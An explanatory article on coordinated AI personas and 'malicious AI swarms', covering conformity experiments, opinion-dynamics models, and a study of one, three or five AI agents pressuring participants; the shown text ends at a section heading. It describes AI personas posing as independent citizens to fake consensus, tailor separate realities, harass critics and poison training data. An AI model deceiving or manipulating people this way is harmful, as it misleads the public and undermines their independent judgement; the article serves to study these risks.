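# Coordinated AI personas, social pressure and the polarisation of opinion

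## What coordinated AI personas are and what people fear from them

An AI persona is a character that an AI system plays online, with a name, a way of writing and an apparent point of view. The people who meet it may not know that it is AI. Coordinated AI personas are several such characters that appear to be separate voices but serve one operator's objective. They worry psychologists, people who study propaganda and the companies that run social platforms, because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a language model makes it easy to invent those others.

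Suppose a woman joins an online group discussion about self-driving cars and writes that cities should allow them on public roads. Five participants answer, all of them AI personas run by one organisation that wants a ban. One brings up software faults, another asks who pays after a crash, a third mentions taxi drivers' jobs, and the last two say they used to be in favour but have changed their minds. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment much like this, except that the participants knew they were talking to AI agents.

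The five are coordinated because they share an objective. They need not post the same text or exchange messages, since a common script is enough. Two AI characters from unrelated operators who happen to take the same side are not coordinated, even if they sound alike. When coordinated accounts make a view look widely held, the result is a synthetic consensus.

### From coordinated accounts to swarms

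Operators staged agreement long before generative AI, using automated accounts and offices full of paid posters. The usual term is coordinated inauthentic behaviour: accounts act together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. The older kind relies on repetition, fixed scripts and manual scheduling, which also makes it easier to spot. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI agents loosen these limits. Their article, which appeared in the journal *Science* in January, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

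- they keep lasting identities and memories;
- they work toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
- they adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's replies;
- they need very little human oversight;
- they can operate on several platforms.

The personas in the car discussion are far from being a swarm if they follow a script and disappear afterwards. They would have to remember the woman the following week, detect which argument made her hesitate and adjust the other characters accordingly, without staff making those decisions.

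In October a largely different team, again with Daniel Thilo Schroeder as first author, made the idea something researchers could test for. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) define swarms by their multiplicity, coordination, persistence, adaptation and collective agency. Collective agency means that the system itself divides up tasks, shares information and shifts effort. They treat all five as matters of degree, and their definition no longer includes working across platforms.

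They also describe four levels. The lowest is AI-assisted content production, where people use a model to write, translate or vary their messages. The second is coordinated synthetic personas, where accounts with distinct identities push aligned content but people still direct most of what they do. The third is adaptive multi-agent campaigning, where agents change messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. The highest, which the team regards as speculative, is a swarm that revises its own intermediate goals. A large number of AI-written posts is therefore not a swarm, and neither is a set of accounts that repost central messages on a schedule.

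Evidence about one level of the ladder doesn't necessarily apply to the others. An experiment with five scripted agents can show what the number of voices does, but not what adaptation adds. A government office that uses a chatbot to write more articles is evidence about neither. Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people contribute accounts, local knowledge and judgement while AI contributes volume. *IO Factory* (Olejnik and Schroeder, 2026) uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for one such arrangement, in which real people's accounts post centrally shaped AI text, so the reader meets no AI persona. Olejnik and Schroeder conclude that investigators cannot tell whether a campaign is organic from the text or a single account, and have to look at behaviour across accounts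 and over time.

UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) warns that one operator could deploy thousands of AI voices that look authentic and talk like locals to create what feels like a grassroots consensus. Individual posts need not be persuasive. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) describes personas that comment, ask leading questions and reinforce group identity so that an interpretation appears "spontaneous and widespread". The *Science* article presents the possible harms to democracy as conditional on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

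### Why other people's agreement has force

The woman in the discussion might give way for two reasons, which the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard named in their 1955 paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Researchers still use their terms. Normative influence is influence to conform with another's positive expectations, so she might agree because she wants to fit in or does not want the group to think her callous about taxi drivers. Informational influence is influence to accept what others report as evidence about reality, so she might agree because five people seem to have thought about it and reached the same answer. The two usually occur together, but not always. People sometimes voice a view they do not believe, and sometimes accept a fact from an opponent whose approval means nothing to them.

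The standard illustration of social pressure is a set of experiments that Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and picked which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. But all the students except one were following Asch's instructions, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they announced the same wrong answer. Asch tested 123 students this way. They went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did.

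Asch then varied the size and unanimity of the majority. Against one opponent, subjects erred 3.6% of the time; against two, 13.6%; against three, 31.8%. Adding more opponents made little difference, with error rates of 35.1% for four and 31.2% for fifteen. Unanimity mattered far more. A single partner who answered correctly cut errors to a quarter of the rate under a unanimous majority, and even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority brought the rate down to 9%. These results fit poorly with the idea that thousands of personas would overwhelm a person by sheer number. Five personas can be unanimous in a small closed discussion, but an open forum nearly always contains somebody who disagrees, so the error rate Asch found under a unanimous majority is probably a poor guide to what happens there.

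Asch's interviews found both kinds of motive. Some who yielded had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right". Others took their disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves and tried to hide it. Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the motives in an experiment with 101 students at New York University. Each student faced three others who gave wrong answers on 24 rounds. Students who sat face to face with them made 7.1 errors on average in the majority's direction. Students who sat behind partitions, where they pressed buttons and saw the others' answers only as lights, made 5.9. Another 15 students sat behind the same partitions but believed they belonged to a team competing for theatre tickets. They made 12.5 errors, although the prize was for accuracy, and seven of them mentioned an obligation to the others without being prompted.

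The 5.9 errors behind the partitions are the main evidence for informational influence, because Asch's subjects made less than one error on average when they judged alone. The partitions did not fully isolate that influence, though, because many students had not grasped that nobody could identify their answers. The set-up also closely resembles coordinated AI personas, because one hidden accomplice at a set of master switches controlled the lights that each student took for three other people's answers.

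Another of their results is evidence against the fear. When students behind the partitions first wrote their answers on a signed sheet that the experimenter would collect, their errors fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The woman in the car discussion has also committed herself publicly before the personas reply, so she may be harder to sway than someone who is only reading.

In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) extended Asch's experiment from lines to political opinions. They first repeated his procedure in Bern, with five confederates per group and 202 students in the analysis. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. They then asked five political questions. When asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72% said yes after the group had said yes, against 29% after the group had said no. The average gap over the five questions was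 38 percentage points. That is a large effect, but it is the gap between two opposite majorities, not between a majority and no majority. The students also answered aloud, so the experiment measured what they were willing to say in the room. The statements were mild, and many students may never have thought about them.

All these majorities appeared to be human. Deutsch and Gerard remarked in passing that a "measuring or computing machine" could exert informational influence, but thought this could hardly be called normative. The experiments with AI agents address the newer question of whether a group of openly artificial agents can make anyone feel left out.

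An operator can exploit the informational side of social pressure because agreement is evidence only to the extent that people have judged independently. Suppose that each of five people is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that a listener starts out undecided. If the five judge separately and all give the same answer, that answer has about an 88% chance of being right. If five personas repeat a single judgement of the same quality, the chance stays at 60%, but a listener who mistakenly believes they judged separately could reasonably put it at 88%. If the operator chose the answer without regard to truth, the agreement is not evidence at all. As Song and colleagues point out, anyone can set up several agents on the same data, so the number of agents has no bearing on their accuracy.

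### Three meanings of polarisation

People also fear that such influence will polarise opinion, but researchers use "polarisation" to mean different things. The simplest to compute is opinion extremity, the distance of one person's opinion from the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, the midpoint is 3.5, so an opinion O has an extremity of |O − 3.5|. Song and colleagues call this quantity polarisation.

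Group divergence is the distance between two groups' opinions, which *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026) computes as the absolute difference between their means. A related measure is the spread of opinion across a whole public, which Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) estimated for 155 countries in *What Societies Are Polarized About*.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. If two people hold opinions of 4.5 and 5.0 and both move to 6.0 after a discussion, their extremity rises from 1.0 and 1.5 to 2.5 each, so they have polarised by that measure. But the gap between them falls from 0.5 to zero, which means they now agree completely by the other measure. The table adds two more invented pairs, with each person treated as a camp of one.

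| Opinions before | Opinions after | Average extremity | Distance between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 and 5.0 | 6.0 and 6.0 | 1.25 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0 |
| 3.0 and 4.0 | 2.0 and 5.0 | 0.5 → 1.5 | 1.0 → 3.0 |
| 2.0 and 5.0 | 5.0 and 5.0 | 1.5 → 1.5 | 3.0 → 0 |

In the last row, one person has changed sides, which an operator might want, but extremity is unchanged.

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people in the opposing camp, however far apart the two camps' opinions are. *Affect, Not Ideology* (Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes) proposed defining polarisation by social distance instead of policy positions. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their own party and the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm); the score is the difference between the two ratings. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United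 States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average difference in the United States rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to 41 in 2016, mainly because feelings toward the other party grew colder. It adds that hostility can increase while disagreement over issues shrinks. A study that records only opinions on self-driving cars therefore cannot show whether people have come to dislike or distrust those on the other side.

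### Persuasion and manipulation

Changing people's minds is not wrong in itself. Campaigners, doctors and friends do it all the time, and a rule against every effective AI argument would also prohibit much ordinary advocacy. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The thesis *Manipulation and Influence* discusses accounts that define manipulation as bypassing or subverting reason, as pressure, or as trickery. On the trickery account, a manipulator tries to get someone to make what the manipulator regards as a mistake in belief, desire or emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this account as the most influential but argues that it fails. Three versions of the car discussion show how much the arrangement matters.

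Suppose first that the operator tells the woman that all five voices are AI and that it runs them. Each voice gives an argument the operator believes is sound. She can check the arguments and give less weight to the number of voices making them. This is persuasion, much like a leaflet with five numbered points. It would be less innocent if the operator knew of a strong counterargument and designed the discussion to keep her from thinking of it.

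Now suppose that she knows the five are AI, but not that the operator has scripted their agreement. Two of them begin undecided and then "come round". The label "AI" is accurate, but she can't learn from it that the changes of mind were scripted. On the trickery account, this is manipulation if the operator wants her to treat five outputs of one script as five assessments, even if every argument is good. Admitting to the script would remove the trick, though perhaps not the discomfort of being outnumbered. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes peer pressure among tactics that could reasonably be called manipulative, but allows that not everyone will accept every item on its list. This is the hardest of the three versions to judge.

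The case is much easier to judge when the personas pose as independent citizens. The operator has planted false beliefs about who is speaking, how many of them there are and what they want, and relies on those beliefs to influence people. Accurate content does not make this acceptable. Five invented neighbours who cite correct accident statistics still mislead the woman about what her neighbours think, even though a fact-check of their posts would find no errors.

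### The claim as a chain

The worry about coordinated AI personas combines five claims, and each needs its own evidence. People often present evidence for one as evidence for all five.

1. One operator can coordinate several AI personas, keeping them distinct, plausible and on the same side. Technical demonstrations and simulations can establish this without any human audience.
2. People encounter the personas, and encounter enough of them together to perceive a group. This can fail even for a large campaign. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, which people ran, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and Schroeder and colleagues report that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.
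3. Their number adds influence beyond that of the messages. Five personas usually post more than one does, so a fair test needs matched exposure, in which one source and several sources deliver the same number of messages. If number turns out to add nothing, the messages may still persuade, but the problem is then AI persuasion in general.
4. The influence polarises. A study has to specify whether it means extremity, group divergence or hostility. Personas that draw everybody to one position could do serious harm while reducing group divergence to zero.
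5. The effect lasts after the discussion ends. Asch's subjects answered aloud, right after hearing the others, and a person who gives way in company may go home with the old opinion intact. Only a later measurement, preferably in private, can tell compliance from a changed mind.

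## Theories of how apparent agreement moves or divides people

Most of the theory concerns the third and fourth claims in that chain, that extra voices add influence of their own and that this influence polarises opinion. On the third claim, the theories differ even on the direction of the effect. Some predict that each added persona gives the operator a little more influence, while others predict that extra personas achieve nothing or drive people away.

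### What one more voice adds

Social impact theory makes the most explicit prediction. The American psychologist Bibb Latané proposed in 1981 that the pressure people feel from others depends on the others' strength (such as their status or ability), immediacy (closeness in space or time) and number. These factors multiply, giving the formula I = f(SIN), so a large crowd with no strength has no impact. When only the number varies, the formula is I = sN^t, where s is the impact of a single person in that situation and t is an exponent below one, so each additional person adds less than the one before.

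Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, describe a test that resembles an online petition. Latané and Davis asked students on the Ohio State campus to sign under "Yes" or "No" to show whether they found local newspaper coverage adequate. The experimenters had already put between 1 and 12 signatures in one column, or left the columns empty or balanced. The 1,008 participants gave 4,032 answers. About 20% of those who would otherwise have chosen the opposite column switched when they saw a single signature, and an average of 36% switched across all the one-sided pages.

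The curve that best fits these results, in percent, is 24N^0.38, where N is the number of signatures. On this curve, five signatures have 1.8 times the effect of one, twelve have 2.6 times the effect, and doubling the effect takes about six times as many signatures. The curve passes 100% at 43 signatures, so it cannot hold for large crowds or predict the effect of thousands of personas. But the signers were strangers who were not present, and most people know about as little about an account they meet online.

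Asch's error rates followed a different pattern, climbing steeply up to three opponents and then levelling off. Latané and Wolf consider the levelling off a small problem for the theory. They find the weak effect of Asch's first two opponents harder to explain, since the first person should matter most. They suggest that his students trusted their eyes enough to need a lot of pressure before any of them yielded. In a replication with 154 high-school students, Gerard, Wilhelmy and Conolley found that conformity kept growing beyond three confederates, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number. Opinions on self-driving cars are probably more like the newspaper questions than Asch's lines, because nobody can check them by looking.

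The theory also covers opposing influences. In another experiment, participants read one-word descriptions of a person from up to 24 acquaintances, some flattering and some not, and said how much they expected to like that person. They behaved as if they subtracted the weaker side's impact from the stronger side's. When several people face the same pressure together, the theory predicts that the pressure is divided among them. If the exponent from the signature study applied, three allies would cut the pressure on the woman in the car discussion by about 40%.

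Serge Moscovici's account of how minorities influence majorities gives reasons to expect that a larger minority can be less persuasive. In Latané and Wolf's summary, a minority persuades by consistency, because people who keep repeating an unpopular view look confident and committed. Members of a larger minority are seldom as consistent with one another as one person is with himself, and they risk less by speaking up, so they get less credit for it. Nemeth, Wachtler and Endicott put one to four confederates among six ordinary participants and had the confederates call blue slides "blue-green". Three confederates had more influence than one or two, but four did not differ significantly from any other number, so the result for four is inconclusive. Participants answered publicly, so anyone who adopted the confederates' answer made the minority look larger, which obscured the effect of its original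 size.

An operator can keep a hundred coordinated AI personas as consistent as one, so they get round the part of Moscovici's argument that concerns consistency. The part about courage still applies, because a hundred voices in agreement do not look brave. Moscovici also held that majorities change what people say while minorities change how they privately see the matter, though Latané and Wolf cite two experiments from 1980 that failed to support this. If he was right, a lone persona that held its ground in a hostile forum might have a more lasting effect than a crowd.

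Because of reactance, adding more personas could even reduce their influence. The psychologist Jack Brehm, who introduced the idea in 1966, argued that people who sense a threat to their freedom to decide want to restore it, sometimes by holding more firmly to the view that others are pushing them to drop. The reaction should be stronger the more they value that freedom and the heavier the pressure seems. Twenty personas who disagree with the woman may look like a campaign where two would look like a discussion, so influence could rise with the first few personas and then fall, though the theory does not give the turning point. Hidden coordination may not provoke her until somebody exposes it, while an open admission that one operator scripts all the voices might provoke her at once.

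### Why agreement can make opinions more extreme

Conformity by itself makes people more alike. In group polarisation, people who already lean one way tend to lean further that way after discussing the matter with one another. Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported in 1969 that French secondary-school students, who on average liked de Gaulle and were critical of Americans, held both attitudes more strongly after group discussion. Group polarisation makes opinions more extreme, though the members of the group often end up closer together.

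One of psychologists' two main explanations is the persuasive-arguments account, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s. In this account, a group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side, and each member hears some of them for the first time. Members shift their views only in response to arguments that are both new to them and convincing. If so, five personas repeating one argument should persuade people no more than one persona would, and one persona giving five good arguments should persuade them as much as five personas giving one each.

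According to the social-comparison account, people like their opinions to go at least as far as their peers' in the direction the group admires. When they learn that others go further than they had supposed, they shift their own opinions that way, even if nobody has given a reason. Adding personas with extreme views in that direction would then shift people's opinions even if the personas made no arguments, as long as people count them as peers.

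Researchers can test persuasive-arguments theory against social comparison theory by giving people the same arguments, with equal exposure, from either one source or several. Only social comparison theory predicts that the number of sources will make a difference. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that both processes operate and that persuasive arguments have the larger effect. If that carries over to AI, a single well-informed chatbot may be nearly as worrying as a crowd of personas.

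### How much a crowd of dependent voices is worth

Most crowds fall somewhere between fully independent judges and copies of a single one, because their members read the same news and talk to each other. Suppose that n voices are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Their average is then as reliable as the average of a smaller number of fully independent voices:

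effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula follows from how errors cancel in an average. When n independent estimates each have an error variance of σ², their average has a variance of σ²/n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because the error the voices share does not cancel. The effective number of voices is the m for which σ²/m equals this variance.

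| Voices | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1 |

If the correlation r between voices is 0.5, a hundred voices carry about as much information as two independent ones. Another nine hundred add almost nothing, because the effective number of independent voices can never exceed 1/r. But a listener cannot see how correlated the voices are and may assume they are independent.

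The formula understates the problem with the personas in one respect, because it treats the shared error as accidental when the operator chooses it. Schroeder and colleagues base part of their case on the loss of independence. Aggregated judgements can be more accurate than those of experts, but only if people judge independently, and coordinated personas remove that independence while the crowd still appears to have it.

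### How personas could silence people without persuading them

According to Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the spiral of silence, people who sense that they are in the minority speak less in public because they fear isolation. Their silence makes their side look smaller still, so more of them fall silent, until one view seems to have won even if most people privately reject it. AI personas could start this process without changing anyone's mind if they outnumbered the people who are visibly speaking. Posts alone cannot show what people privately think, so for *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) surveyed active members of political communities on Reddit about the opinions they keep to themselves.

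Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, put bots into a simulation of this process. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, set out the rules for the ordinary agents, which they reused without the bots:

- Each agent holds one of two opinions, with equal probability, and never changes it.
- Each has a fixed willingness to self-censor and a level of confidence that can rise and fall.
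- At every step an agent looks at the neighbours who are speaking and computes (supporters − opponents) / (supporters + opponents). A positive result raises its confidence and a negative one lowers it.
- The agent speaks if its confidence exceeds its willingness to self-censor. Silent neighbours do not count.

As on a social platform, a few accounts in the network have very many links. In a highly polarised setting, bots making up only 2–4% of the network could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on their position and the network's density.

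The agents start out evenly divided, and such a network tends towards one dominant opinion even without bots, so by symmetry each side should win about half the time. If "tip" means that the bots' side comes out on top, the bots raise its chance of winning from about one in two to two in three. Cabrera and colleagues also found that separate communities protect a minority opinion, and that a minority of less than about 30% goes silent without any manipulation. They cite earlier research in which what people saw online only slightly affected their estimate of public opinion, so the model's first step may be weak in practice. Since the agents' opinions are fixed, the tipping share measures only how many bots it takes to change who speaks, not what people believe.

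### Models in which some agents never change their minds

Other models let opinions move. In the simplest, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the weight that i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to one. A persona is an agent that gives all its weight to itself, so its opinion never changes. If all the personas hold one position and everyone listens to them, directly or through others, the whole population ends up at that position. Giving the personas less weight only delays this. Real publics do not converge this way, so the model is missing some kind of resistance.

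In Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model of opinion change, people keep returning part of the way to the opinion they started with. Someone who listens only to personas at position P settles at αP + (1 − α)x(0), where x(0) is the person's starting opinion and α is their openness to influence. A user with an openness of 0.3 who starts at +1 and hears only personas at +3 moves no further than +1.6, however long the campaign lasts.

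Bounded confidence is another kind of resistance, in which people average only the opinions within a certain distance of their own and ignore the rest. Hegselmann and Krause (2002) analysed it alongside the two older models in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*. In their model, a population can split into clusters that no longer affect each other, and a persona whose opinion is too far from its audience's has no influence on them.

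Physicists call agents that cling to one opinion zealots. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a model with zealots on both sides of a two-way choice. Once there are enough zealots, most persuadable agents side with the larger group of them. In *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026), a single bot shifts the network only if its strength exceeds a sharp threshold, whatever the pattern of links. Among language-model agents, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) derives a tipping point beyond which stubborn members win over the group, but in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) they mostly just prevented agreement.

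The effect on polarisation depends on where the personas stand. In a simple example, two users hold opinions of +1 and −1 on a scale with its midpoint at 0. In each of ten rounds, each user moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the personas they meet, which leaves 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the original distance. If the first user meets personas at +3 and the second meets personas at −3, they end at about +2.3 and −2.3, and the gap between them grows from 2 to about 4.6. If both meet personas at +3, they end at about +2.3 and +1.6, and the gap shrinks to about 0.7.

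| Personas | Final opinions | Gap (2 at the start) | Average extremity (1 at the start) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At +3 for one user, −3 for the other | +2.3 and −2.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| All at +3 | +2.3 and +1.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| All at +3, but users ignore voices more than 3 points away | +2.3 and −1.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The users respond in the same way in the first two rows, but group divergence more than doubles in one and falls by almost two thirds in the other. Extremity rises in both, so a researcher who measured only extremity would call both results polarisation. In the last row, which adds bounded confidence, the personas still all take one side, but the user at −1 is too far from their position to be influenced. Only the other user moves, so the gap grows. An operator trying to persuade everybody could therefore divide them by accident.

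*The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021) reports a similar effect in a richer model. Its agents are arranged in a ring, hold several beliefs each and pass messages to their neighbours. The more alike two agents are, the likelier one is to adopt the other's belief. The study added a bot with fixed beliefs and varied how many agents it could reach and how often it sent messages. Bots with few links and rare messages could spread their beliefs further than busy, well-connected ones. A busy bot changes its direct contacts so much that their friends stop listening to them, and without support from those friends the contacts often drop the bot's beliefs as well. The result depends on people listening mainly to those who resemble them, which is plausible but does not hold equally for every subject.

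### From synthetic consensus to separate realities

The *Science* article on AI swarms argues that swarms could produce both outcomes in the example. To create synthetic consensus, a swarm plants the same story in many separate communities and adds likes, so that people on both sides of a divide think a majority has formed. This resembles the second row of the table, where everyone hears personas at +3. To create tailored realities, a swarm gives each community misleading material in its own language and emotional tone, which an operator can design to keep groups apart. This resembles the first row. Different operators could use both methods at once, but the methods would have opposite effects on group divergence, and the article does not estimate the size of either effect.

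Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways "conditional claims", and the steps that lead to them are on very different footing.

| Step in the argument | Standing |
| --- | --- |
| Language models write persuasive text and can shift deep-seated beliefs | Laboratory finding |
| AI-made material appears in election campaigns | Documented: deepfakes in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States in 2024 |
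| One operator runs thousands of personas that adapt in real time | Projection |
| People follow the apparent consensus more than the evidence | Assumption: experiments show that people follow others, but not that they generally rank them above evidence |
| Tailored realities keep groups from agreeing | Projection |
| The effects spread to people whom the personas never reach | Projection |

Most of the other harms the article lists do not depend on persuading anyone. Personas could drive journalists, politicians or researchers out of public life with harassment that looks like spontaneous anger. People who learn that much of what they read is machine-made may distrust all of it and retreat into private groups, where they meet fewer opponents. Others may accuse real users of being bots. Platforms might respond by favouring celebrities and verified accounts, which would make ordinary people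 less visible. Accumulated doubts about courts and electoral commissions could make it easier to postpone an election. The article also describes the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently to influence future AI models by getting developers' web crawlers to collect the articles as training data. That tactic is documented, but the other harms are mostly forecasts, and the article names trends that could reduce them, such as growing scepticism and a return to accountable news outlets.

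### Whether anyone gains from a divided public

Someone running AI personas can have them all agree or split them into two opposing groups. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) offers a reason to prefer division, using a mathematical model of an elite that needs majority support. In every period the elite learns which of two policies it now wants, and it can pay to change p, the share of the public that supports the first policy. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. Because the elite may want the opposite policy next time, its safest course is to keep the public close to an even split, where a small push can produce either majority. Kunievsky proves that if the elite moves opinion from p to p′, then |p′ − ½| ≤ |p − ½|. The elite either leaves opinion alone or brings it nearer to 50/50, and it does so faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

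An elite in power has less reason to keep the public evenly divided when it faces a rival, because the rival can also capture a divided public easily. The elite may instead prefer a majority just large enough that overturning it would cost the rival more than it is worth. Suppose that getting its policy is worth 1 to the rival and that shifting a share x of the public costs kx². The rival will then shift opinion by at most 1/√k. If k is 100, that is 10 percentage points, so a majority of 60% is safe for one period. If k is 10, the safe majority is about 82%. Once k falls below 4, overturning even unanimity is worth the cost to the rival. Cheaper persuasion could therefore first encourage an elite to build broad agreement and then, as costs fall further, make doing so pointless. In Kunievsky's numerical solutions for a long contest, very cheap persuasion leads back to an even split.

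The model covers any means of shifting opinion, from schools to chatbots. It assumes that elites can pay to shift opinion, but whether coordinated AI personas can do this is disputed. It also measures polarisation only by how evenly opinion splits, so a public divided 50/50 over a question nobody cares about counts as maximally polarised, and one in which 90% despise the other 10% counts as fairly united. The result therefore does not imply that elites would want people to hold extreme views or hate each other.

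There seems to be no published formal reply to Kunievsky's model. A week after it appeared, Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reported two preregistered online trials with representative samples of Americans and found that AI chatbots reduced polarisation. The trials do not refute Kunievsky's argument, which concerns what a self-interested elite would choose to do, but they are evidence against assuming that AI persuasion is inherently divisive.

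### The number that theory leaves blank

All these models need a figure for how much weight a person gives each voice. In Latané's formula it is the strength of the source, in DeGroot's the weight w, and in the two-user example the tenth of the distance covered in each round. Theorists have to assume it or fit it to data. Studies of human majorities cannot provide it for AI personas, because people may give an openly artificial voice less weight as a peer but just as much as a source of information. They may also give full weight to a persona they believe is human, until they learn that it isn't. Latané and Wolf also point out that social impact theory does not specify when influence will occur, or when a publicly voiced opinion becomes a private belief.

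The missing figure makes a large difference. If the two users moved a hundredth of the way in each round rather than a tenth, opposing personas would widen the gap between them from 2 to about 2.4 instead of 4.6.

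## Experiments that vary the number of AI agents

Song and colleagues at the National University of Singapore tested how much difference an extra AI agent makes when the arguments stay the same. Their experiment is the main evidence that a group of agents openly identified as AI can exert social pressure on people.

### One script for one, three or five agents

The team analysed answers from 94 English-speaking adults recruited online and randomly assigned to talk with one agent (31 people), three agents (33) or five (30). Each participant discussed by text whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads and whether violent video games contribute to youth violence. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. Each agent had a name and a cartoon face, but NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025) stresses that participants always knew they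 were talking to AI.

The researchers wrote the arguments in advance. The case against self-driving cars, for example, covered imperfect technology, surveillance and responsibility for accidents. A single agent gave all the arguments, while groups of three or five agents took turns giving the same ones in the same order. Tightly set prompts limited the language model GPT-4 to picking out details such as the participant's name and writing short replies to what the participant said. A separate host agent introduced each topic and asked everyone for their views. The session lasted about 45 minutes.

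Before and after the discussions, participants answered five questions on each topic on a scale from 1 to 6, with no neutral option. One asked how they would vote if there were a referendum the next day. If O is a person's rating, the opinion change ΔO depends on which side the agents took:

ΔO = O_after − O_before, if the agents supported the statement

ΔO = O_before − O_after, if the agents opposed it

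A positive value therefore always means movement towards the agents. The change in extremity, ΔP, ignores which side the agents took:

ΔP = |O_after − 3.5| − |O_before − 3.5|

Suppose the woman in the car discussion starts at 4.5, meets agents who want a ban and ends at 4.0. Her ΔO is +0.5 and her ΔP is −0.5, because the agents have moved her towards the middle. If the agents share her view and she ends at 5.0, both values are +0.5.

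### What changed with the number of agents

The table gives the main results. A dash marks a group that did not differ significantly from the others.

| Outcome | One agent | Three agents | Five agents | Significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movement towards disagreeing agents | −0.161 | +0.509 | – | Three vs one |
| Change in extremity with agreeing agents | +0.252 | +0.132 | +0.580 | Five vs three |
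| Normative influence, self-driving cars (1 to 7) | 3.129 | – | 3.833 | Five vs one |
| Normative influence, video games (1 to 7) | 2.919 | – | 3.717 | Five vs one |
| People who said they felt pressure to agree | 1 of 31 | 4 of 33 | 6 of 30 | No test reported |

Among people whose agents disagreed with them, those who met three agents moved about half a point towards the agents' position, and those who met one moved slightly away. The gap between the groups is 0.67 points, and the reported standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.1. The movement away from the single agent could be due to chance. The same arguments therefore persuaded people when three agents shared them out but not, on average, when one agent gave them all, which is hard to explain if only arguments matter.

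The effect appeared on only one of the two topics. On video games, with agreeing and disagreeing agents taken together, people moved 0.327 points towards three agents and 0.219 points away from a single agent. On self-driving cars, the groups hardly differed (p = 0.92).

When the agents agreed with the participant, opinions became more extreme in all three groups, with the largest increase in the five-agent group. Even a single agreeing agent raised extremity by a quarter of a point, a change unlikely to be due to chance in a group of 31.

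The team measured normative influence by asking participants to rate two statements, that they had felt obliged to agree during the discussion and that they had accepted the agents' opinion without being persuaded. Scores were higher with five agents than with one on both topics, and also higher with three agents than with one when the agents disagreed with the participant. But the reported averages were all below 4, the middle of the scale, and four in five of the people who met five agents reported no pressure when asked directly.

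Participants who did feel social pressure described it much as people describe pressure from human groups. One felt like an outsider "for a split second" when told that the three agents all agreed. Another, who had talked with five agents, compared them to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Others wrote of being "ganged up on" or almost cornered. Nearly all these remarks came from discussions in which the agents disagreed with the participant.

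Deutsch and Gerard had expected a machine to exert informational influence but little normative influence. Song and colleagues found the reverse, since their measure of informational influence did not differ significantly between the groups on either topic or with either stance. Consistent with this, when the agents disagreed, participants rated five agents and one agent equally knowledgeable, at 4.97 out of 7. Similar proportions also called the opposing arguments accurate and convincing (10 of 31 with one agent, 9 of 33 with three and 11 of 30 with five).

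People may still treat agreement among AI agents as evidence. The informational questions asked participants whether the agents' opinion had influenced or persuaded them. Participants would say yes whether they found an argument convincing or reasoned that three agents were unlikely to be wrong, so their answers do not show which of these happened.

### How well the results hold up

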